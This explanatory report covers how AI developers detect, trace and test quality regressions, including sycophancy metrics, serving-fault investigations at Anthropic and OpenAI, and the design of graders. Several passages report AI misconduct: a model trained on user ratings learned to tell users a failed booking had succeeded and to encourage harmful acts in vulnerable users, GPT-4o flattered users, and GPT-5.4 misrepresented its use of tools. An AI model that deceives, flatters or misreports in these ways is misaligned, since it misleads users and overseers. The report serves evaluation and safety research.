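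OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. OpenAI found replies acceptable on emotional reliance 94.5% of the time for GPT-5.1 Instant, 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. This card has no sycophancy score either, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August update, has no section on the subject. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

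These scores cannot replace a sycophancy score, because a model can overpraise a business plan without making its users dependent on it. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and August 2026 cards don't show whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

A low average rate of sycophancy can hide much higher rates in some areas. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether its model Claude was willing to disagree, hold its position and give only deserved praise when people asked for personal guidance. The published results, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, show sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

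### Experiments on training for approval

It is hard to tell what caused the GPT-4o incident, because OpenAI released several changes at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that isolated the effect of ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users played by language models. They turned the users' reactions into thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, trained the model to make the approved replies more likely, and repeated the cycle.

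Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

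In another scenario, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about things like drug use or violence. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging such behavior, and their background notes suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

General tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour the model had learned. Even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, training often left scores on two public sycophancy benchmarks unchanged. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A developer that adds a sycophancy test after an incident may therefore still miss flattery aimed at a few people.

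These results show that the mechanism can work, but give little idea of how often it does. The simulated users were crude, and Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that harmful replies would earn approval. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but today's models are far more capable and have had different safety training. They ran no experiment with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which seems plausible after GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to many users, and nobody has shown that the update singled out vulnerable people.

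Williams and Carroll later worked at OpenAI on a way to check a model before release without asking whether users like it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. Researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write a new one. Graders then count known kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. After release, the team repeats the count on live traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

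In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. Among behaviours whose live rate had changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

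Some of the simulation's forecasts were badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search, and this happened 21 times as often as predicted. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user would respond to weeks of flattery. But OpenAI could have used it to check HH's replies to thousands of real requests for flattery before release, as long as the graders or the audit could recognise it.

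### What ratings are still good for

Some critics would keep approval out of training altogether. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5, the software that chose which model should answer each request was still learning from users' preferences, measured correctness, and the occasions when users switched models by hand.

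There is a good case for collecting ratings. In this incident, user feedback helped reveal within a weekend a fault that OpenAI's offline tests had missed. A thumbs-down, as OpenAI says, usually means that something went wrong, and a developer can often find out what. In 2026 the company was testing new models on conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong. A grading model with web access checked the new answers, so the user's complaint did not decide the score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeated the specific error that the user had reported.

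A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the shop's customers may give one for a correct answer or for an improper refund. Disapproval can be ambiguous too. Some users who disliked GPT-5's cooler tone said they had lost a friend. They may have been reporting a real decline in warmth or missing the flattery that OpenAI had set out to remove, and a fall in ratings would look the same in both cases. OpenAI responded partly by letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH's A/B test suggests that it would have helped meet that goal.

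## How do developers trace complaints to a cause?

Complaints and falling ratings show developers that users are unhappy, but usually not why. The online shop had an easy case because an engineer could replay the one conversation a customer had complained about. A large developer is more likely to start with thousands of vague, contradictory reports. Some of the users who sent them have run into a fault, while others may be using the product more, giving it harder tasks or expecting more from it than before.

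Anthropic and OpenAI have described three such investigations in unusual detail. Each company was investigating its own product, and outsiders could check little of what it reported, except in the most recent case, where two heavy users had kept enough records to do their own analysis.

### Anthropic, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. The reports were inconsistent, as some users saw a steep decline, others noticed nothing, and a few found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers.

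Anthropic eventually found three faults, all in the way it served the models.

| Fault | Active in 2025 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The likeliest next token sometimes went missing |

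The routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). It first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across machines, which misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

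About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A low error rate can affect many users when each sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a person who sends 44 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

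Stickiness helps explain why the complaints were so contradictory. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 1% of all messages go to the wrong servers. If the errors fall at random, about 395 people are affected, most of them only once. If routing is completely sticky, ten people have all 50 of their messages misrouted and the other 990 have none. The overall error rate is the same, but those ten people are sure the model is broken, while the people they ask have seen no problem.

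The output corruption was easier to recognise. Anthropic had misconfigured some of its servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A single English reply containing a Thai greeting was good evidence of a fault, because a change in the user's expectations could not have caused it.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find, partly because an earlier workaround had been hiding it. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added the workaround. The cause was inconsistent rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler carried out some steps with 32, so different parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, engineers corrected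 the rounding and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

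Users' reports also helped engineers decide where else to look. Anthropic reversed the faulty change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and reversed it there eight days later. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Finding a real fault does not show that it explains all the complaints. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its log of status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults and was still watching reports about Opus 4.1. The output corruption, which had affected that model, appears only in the full account Anthropic published on 17 September.

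Anthropic's usual checks had missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see an error message, correct the line and still pass the test, although a user would have noticed the extra steps. Scores also varied too much from run to run to reveal a small decline. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed, the score on a test that sampled all Sonnet 4 traffic would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. And a test that bypasses the production routing cannot detect a routing error.

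The faults overlapped, which made it harder to connect complaints to changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's routine adjustment. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they often kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug.

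Anthropic said it would write evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

OpenAI faced a similar wave of complaints about Codex, a coding agent that reads, edits and runs code for its user. The complaints increased around 15 September 2025, when the company launched a new model for Codex, GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the team investigated even though neither its own use of the product nor its main metrics gave immediate evidence of a problem.

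OpenAI first made complaints traceable. A new version of its program let users mark a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and describe what had happened. Engineers could then follow the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

The team also reduced the number of possible causes. All of OpenAI's staff moved to the setup that outside customers had, so that they would encounter the same faults. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and started removing another 80. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test.

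A small group then spent a working week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

| Suspected cause | How the team tested it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Evaluations on each type, plus a model of user retention | Slightly worse results |
| Summarising long conversations | Evaluations with repeated summaries | Performance fell as summaries accumulated |
| Token selection | Examination of replies that changed language | A bug in under 0.25% of sessions |
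| Slow replies | Measurements of response time | Faster overall, but the model retried some tasks with longer time limits |
| New versions of the program | Evaluations on every version since 0.40 | No decline, and about 10% fewer tokens from 0.45 |
| Changes to the prompts | Evaluations of two months of changes | No contribution |
| Web search | Evaluations of its effect | No contribution |
| Encoding of requests | Comparison of raw tokens across months of versions | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

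The token-selection bug was in software that restricts which tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and some replies switched from English to another language halfway through. The team also confirmed that Codex sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again after failing to edit it. This usually works, but the file is lost if the user interrupts between the two steps. An average score gives little weight to such a rare failure, even if it is serious for the user.

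The investigators used a retention model to look for links between whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour and details of their requests, including the software version, time of day, subscription, server cluster and hardware. Hardware is useful to compare because users don't know which machine handles their requests. If people on older machines leave more often than people on newer ones at the same hour, rising expectations are an unlikely reason.

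Such a link does not prove that the hardware caused the problem. Older machines might be slower or serve different regions, and a search through many variables will turn up some links by chance. People can also keep returning to a product for bad reasons, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. OpenAI had better grounds for acting because its evaluations on each type of hardware supported the same conclusion, and it took the older machines out of service.

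Tibo and the team concluded that the complaints came from several small faults combined with changes in how people used Codex, not from a single large cause. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, but users were connecting more outside tools, and more sessions were long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. OpenAI improved the summaries, warned users about long conversations and recommended simpler setups. It is debatable whether this counts as a decline in the product or as more demanding use of it, because users chose to have longer sessions but OpenAI had built the summarising feature that encouraged them.

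The team gives no sample sizes, so it is unclear how small a decline the evaluations could have detected, and therefore how strongly they count against a larger fault in Codex. The tests also mostly compared versions of the software around the model. Complaints had grown around the launch of a new model, but the team reports no comparison between that model and its predecessor on the kinds of task people were complaining about. Some users may have preferred the old model. OpenAI treated the matter as unfinished and set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

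### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating another set of complaints. Developers said that Claude Code ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through staff use or its evaluations. On 23 April, it named three causes, all in the harness, and said that customers who reached the models directly through its API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected.

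In the earliest change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Tests before release had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, and Anthropic had judged the decline acceptable. When complaints came in, it made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now called "the wrong tradeoff".

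The next cause was a bug in a feature meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. It also stores a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, this copy expires and the servers must process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume.

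The program should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning only once, when the user came back. Instead it did so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Suppose a developer went to lunch after Claude had worked out that a file must not change. When the developer returned, Claude could still see its edits but not the reasons for them, and each new step erased more. Users described this as forgetfulness and repetition. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing its stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out unusually fast.

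The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in conversations that users had left idle, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. When the company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

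The last change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That model tends to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to use at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline, but during the investigation engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

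A drop on one evaluation out of several is modest evidence, since a team that runs enough tests will see one of them fall by chance. Both models did worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also did not need to be very sure, because removing two sentences carried little risk. But the drop does not show that the word limits caused many of the complaints. The limits were in place for only four days, and the complaints had started weeks earlier.

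None of the three causes was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for people who had installed the fix. Complaints about new sessions in those six days would therefore suggest another cause, but Anthropic has not published daily complaint counts.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version the public gets. Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

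### What two users found in their own logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published a diagnosis on the code-sharing site GitHub three weeks before Anthropic published its own. She wrote that Claude Code had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The analysis used the logs of Ben Vanik, her collaborator according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Vanik posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the model. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under suspicion, did the analysis and wrote the report.

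The main finding is about how much the model read before changing anything. The last column is calculated from the report's counts and percentages.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read | Approximate number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 1,200 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 14,400 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 14,900 |

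These are counts of what the model did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how good it used to be. They also fit what users described, since a model that edits code without reading the surrounding code is likely to break something.

But most of the fall happened too early to be explained by the three changes that Anthropic named, none of which came before March. Reads per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later. The model also seems to have been reasoning less by then. The logs contain a coded signature for each block of reasoning, and where the reasoning was visible, the signature closely tracked its length (a correlation of 0.97). Judging by the signatures, typical reasoning was already 67% shorter in late February.

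Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered a partial explanation on Hacker News. The report had blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, but Cherny said the change affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. He said adaptive thinking tended to work better than a fixed reasoning budget.

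Cherny then read five conversations submitted by another user. Each request had asked for high effort, so he ruled out the changed default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version or a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the conversations soon reported more poor results. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo also said no combination of effort settings had helped.

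Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better than any cause in Anthropic's published account, which does not mention it. The evidence for it is five conversations that a dissatisfied user picked out, so it is plausible but unproven. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the logs align closely with Anthropic's three causes, though not every claim has been verified. That conclusion seems right for March, but it seems to overstate how well the three causes explain the February symptoms.

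The logs also have weaknesses. The "good" period contains only about 1,200 edits, and Vanik had lost his January records. In early March he went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different projects need different amounts of reading, so some of the March decline may reflect the new work. The new work cannot explain the decline in February, when he was still running a few sessions on two parts of one project.

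Other figures in the report are less persuasive. Vanik had a script that detected phrases such as "should I continue?" and stopped the model from quitting early. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. But he had added each phrase after seeing the model use it, so the script was bound to match the later behaviour better than the earlier. The report also does not establish that the script was running before 8 March.

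The report also tested a popular theory that Anthropic rationed reasoning during American working hours, but after 8 March the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside those hours. The report still concluded that reasoning depended on demand, because it was shortest around 5pm and 7pm Pacific time, when many Americans are online. If short reasoning counts in favour of the theory both during working hours and in the evening, the data are not much of a test.

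### The quarrel over Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about how Anthropic answered them than about the faults. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several people said they felt "gaslit". On Hacker News, users objected that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report on GitHub while Cherny was describing a possible fault on a forum that most customers never read. Another user defended Cherny, noting that the two replies were five hours apart and that new data had come in between them.

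Anthropic replied that it had disclosed the lower default effort in its list of changes and in a message inside the program. The change was therefore not a silent update, which is a change in behaviour that a developer doesn't make public. But a user who sees such a message still can't tell how much worse their own results will be. One developer on Hacker News said they hadn't known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day repairing the results.

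Users also suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse because it was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had prepared for tenfold growth but had seen closer to 80-fold growth in revenue and usage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models.

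The published evidence doesn't establish the motive for the changes. Lower effort, deleted reasoning and shorter replies all save computing power, but they were also meant to make Claude Code faster or less wordy. Engineers could find the fault without knowing the motive, though it may matter a lot to customers deciding whether to trust the next update. Willison concluded only that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models themselves were not to blame.

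Some of the numbers quoted during the dispute do not measure a decline. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and OpenAI's models in around 30%. But the rate was 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, so the tests show a large difference between companies and almost none between versions of Claude. The chief executive of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That would be a decline over time, but nobody can tell what caused it without knowing the tasks and the method.

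### Separating a decline from its look-alikes

Heavier use can raise the number of complaints even when quality has not changed, as the shop found in December. It can also make the model seem worse to a single user. Someone who sends 20 requests a day to a model that fails 2% of the time sees about two failures in a five-day week. If they come to rely on the model and send 100 requests a day, they see about two failures every day. They may well feel that the model has got worse, but dividing their failures by their requests would show that the failure rate is still about 2%.

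A shift toward harder tasks is more difficult to rule out, because it raises the failure rate itself. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 95% of simple tasks and 70% of complex ones. If complex tasks are a fifth of the work, it succeeds in 90% of tasks overall. If they grow to half of the work, it succeeds in 82.5%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A developer can check for this by comparing similar sessions, such as those of similar length with a similar number of tools. Rerunning the same stored tasks on the old and new versions is a better check, if the old version and its harness are still available.

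When users' expectations rise, a model can seem worse even if it fails no more often than before. One Hacker News user argued that people had complained of a decline in every model since GPT-4 but never offered evidence, although they had their old conversations to compare. Another replied that Claude Code had recently done much worse on almost the same task it had solved two weeks earlier. A single attempt on each date isn't enough to distinguish a decline from chance. With many stored tasks, graders could judge old and new replies without knowing which was which, so their expectations would affect both equally.

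A fault often affects only some users, which can also help developers trace it. The Claude Code deletion bug, for instance, occurred only after an hour's pause. Suppose Anthropic had counted how often users corrected the model before and after the change on 26 March. The figures here are invented.

| Share of turns that users corrected | Before 26 March | After 26 March | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
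| Sessions without a long pause | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Sessions with a pause of over an hour | 7% | 15% | 8 points |

Paused sessions had more corrections even before the change, perhaps because people leave their hardest work overnight. Higher expectations or harder tasks might have raised the correction rate in both groups. Judging by the sessions without a pause, such causes added about one point, which leaves 8 − 1 = 7 points for the bug. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the bug, so the estimate would be misleading if users had also begun to save more difficult work for long sessions.

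The comparison can also count against a favoured explanation. Some people on Hacker News reported the same decline when they used Claude through other companies' coding tools, which did not contain Anthropic's three harness changes, so those changes cannot explain what they saw. They may have started to notice ordinary mistakes after reading the complaints, or they may have encountered a different fault.

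Developers can usually best confirm a suspected cause by removing it to see whether the fault disappears, then restoring it to see whether the fault returns. They can do this safely on stored conversations. Reversing a change for everyone and waiting for complaints to stop is less reliable, because complaints may also stop when people lose interest, leave or hear that the company has fixed the problem.

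### A poll about Gemini

Developers cannot make any of these comparisons from a poll of users' impressions. In November 2026, the technology site Android Authority published the results of a poll that had asked readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of voters said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use Gemini. Among voters other than those who did not use Gemini, just under 65% said yes.

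The poll's respondents were self-selected. It appeared on 14 October in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), an article whose author called Gemini's performance as a car assistant "horrendous", so dissatisfied readers had more reason to open it and vote. A random sample of 1,200 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. More votes would shrink that margin but would not correct the self-selection. The results also show no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved.

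The question would have been hard to answer even with a perfectly representative poll, because "Gemini" had changed in several ways at once. Google had shut down its older Assistant in September and left Gemini to replace it (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*), so some voters may have been comparing the two. On 30 September, Google also unveiled a new flagship model, Gemini 4. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the model's benchmark scores were impressive but that some people found it weaker in real use, which Google disputed.

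On 9 October, Google took its newer models away from free users and its Pro models away from subscribers to the cheapest plan. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) describes the resulting anger. A subscriber who lost the Pro models five days before the poll opened had a good reason to say that Gemini had got worse, even if every model still performed as it had in September. A driver who missed Assistant, or someone who disliked Gemini 4, would have given the same answer for a different reason. To separate these causes, Google would have to sort complaints by product, subscription and model version, then rerun the same requests on the products and models each group had before and after the changes.

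## How does a complaint become a regression test?

A developer can trace a complaint to its cause and fix the fault, but a later change may bring it back. In its training material on coding agents, Anthropic advises the team responsible for an incident to write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. The complaint itself makes a poor test because it contains personal details and describes a conversation that may never happen again in the same form.

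The customer who was promised a refund on day 45 had bought a jacket from the online shop and mentioned that she had just lost her job. The new model wrongly promises this refund in about one in five attempts.

### From one conversation to a set of cases

The shop first asks the customer for permission to use the conversation, or removes everything that could identify her. It replaces her name, address and order number with invented ones, because a model may react differently to a message full of blanks. Her job loss is personal too, but it seems to trigger the fault, so the shop keeps it and removes the employer's name. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing platform that removes personal data and secrets such as passwords before a recorded conversation can become a test case.

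Next, the engineer tries to reproduce the failure. The assistant's reply depended on what the order tool returned that day, and the order record has since changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this problem by recording each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, so that an engineer can replay some steps from the record and run the others live. The shop replays the order lookup and runs the new model live. It also freezes the test's clock at day 45 so that the order is the same age every time the test runs.

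Chawla and Koul tried their method on six recorded incidents, including one in which an agent took the refund amount from the order number. Their tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code every time. But they wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and simulated the models, so the result shows only that the mechanism works.

Recorded tool replies can cause false failures if the test replays them in a fixed sequence. A new version of the assistant that looks up the returns policy before the customer's order would then receive the wrong reply. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) avoids this by matching each recorded reply to the assistant's request.

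If a fault appears in one attempt in five, an engineer may well replay the conversation several times without seeing it. Fourteen attempts give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁴).

The engineer then looks for the shortest case that still fails, deleting parts of the conversation and running the rest 20 times after each deletion. Removing the questions about delivery and sizes makes no difference, but removing the mention of the job loss stops the failures. One message remains: "I bought this jacket 45 days ago and I've just lost my job. Can I have my money back?" For faults that appear only late in a long conversation, the engineer has to keep more of it.

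The shop writes down the requirement that the assistant violated: after day 30 it must not promise or pay a refund, whatever the customer's circumstances, but it may offer store credit. This raises unsettled questions, such as whether day 30 itself counts and what happens if the jacket is faulty. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. The shop's manager decides that day 30 counts and that faulty goods fall under a different rule. Song gives every rule a permanent identifier, so that old tests still point to the right rule after other rules change. Song also has developers specify what happens when information is missing. For example, if the order lookup fails, the assistant should say that it cannot check the date rather than assume that the order is too old.

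A single message covers only one way of triggering the fault. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools in their incidents, and their tests detected 51. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because each recording supplied just one input. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied code that models had repaired after a software update. Tests with typical inputs missed 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%.

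The shop therefore adds a late request with a different hardship, requests on either side of the deadline, and a failed order lookup. It also adds a request on day 12, when the customer is entitled to a refund. Without cases like that, an assistant could pass by refusing every request. For a similar reason, Anthropic's tests of web search in Claude included questions that Claude should answer without searching.

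### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Use in the refund case | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Look for a call to the payment tool or a set phrase | Misses a fault, or rejects a good reply, that its author did not foresee |
| Check of the final state | Compare the payment records with the correct result | Ignores what the assistant told the customer |
| Model grader with a rubric | Decide whether the reply promises a refund | Gives a confident but wrong verdict |
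| Human review | Judge unclear replies and check the model grader | Is slow, and reviewers disagree |

Exact checks are fast and give the same result every time, but they cover only the problems their author anticipated. In a worked example from Anthropic, a coding agent adds logging to an insurer's software. One script looks for data fields marked as personal and finds none, although the log contains a customer's phone number in a free-text field. A second check, which forbids logging the response at all, catches the leak.

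*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a widely used set of customer service tasks in which a program compares the database after each simulated conversation with the state it should be in, for example with the return processed correctly. The assistant can use any wording and still pass. But this check alone would have passed the conversation that the shop's customer complained about, because the assistant promised a refund but no money moved, so the database was still in the expected state.

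A target state can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. Anthropic considers this a flaw in the test, but the airline might disagree, which is another reason to write the requirement before choosing the grader.

A model grader can recognise a promise in any wording, but its reliability varies. Zeloni and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models could spot answers that the supplied documents did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the cheap gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.60 and gpt-4o scored 0.78, though gpt-4o's score ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The more lasting finding is that the cheap model's unreliability was not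 apparent from its output, since every verdict was well formed and came with a plausible explanation.

Zeloni and colleagues want at least 100 human-labelled cases before a model grader can influence important decisions, and a new check whenever the grading model changes. The shop gives its grader the refund rule and the order date, and asks only whether the reply tells the customer that they will or may get their money back. Anthropic suggests letting a grader answer "Unknown". Song counts an inconclusive verdict on a safety rule as a failure.

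Human judgments are the usual reference for checking a model grader, but people also disagree with each other. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), two people judged 60 replies from a marketing assistant. They agreed on 83.3%, but both accepted most replies, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36.

Maiorano also compared a model grader with the assistant's automated checks. The model accepted 13 of the 20 replies that the checks had rejected, mostly because the checks had rejected them for slowness, which the model could not detect. It rejected 9 of the 40 that the checks had accepted, for faults such as invented features and truncated text. Each method found problems that the other missed. The shop uses both a check of the payment records and a model grader, requires a reply to pass both, and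 has a person read unclear replies.

### Repeated runs and the pass mark

Since the assistant's replies vary, the shop has to decide how many successful attempts count as a pass. Researchers use two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

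pass^k = pᵏ

With a success rate of 90% and k = 3, pass@k is 99.9% and pass^k is 72.9%. With k = 10, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is about 35%.

pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), the set of customer service tasks mentioned above, introduced pass^k because a support assistant has to be right every time. To estimate it, testers run a task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains no failure, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Ten attempts contain 120 different groups of three. If nine of the ten succeed, 84 of those groups contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 70%.

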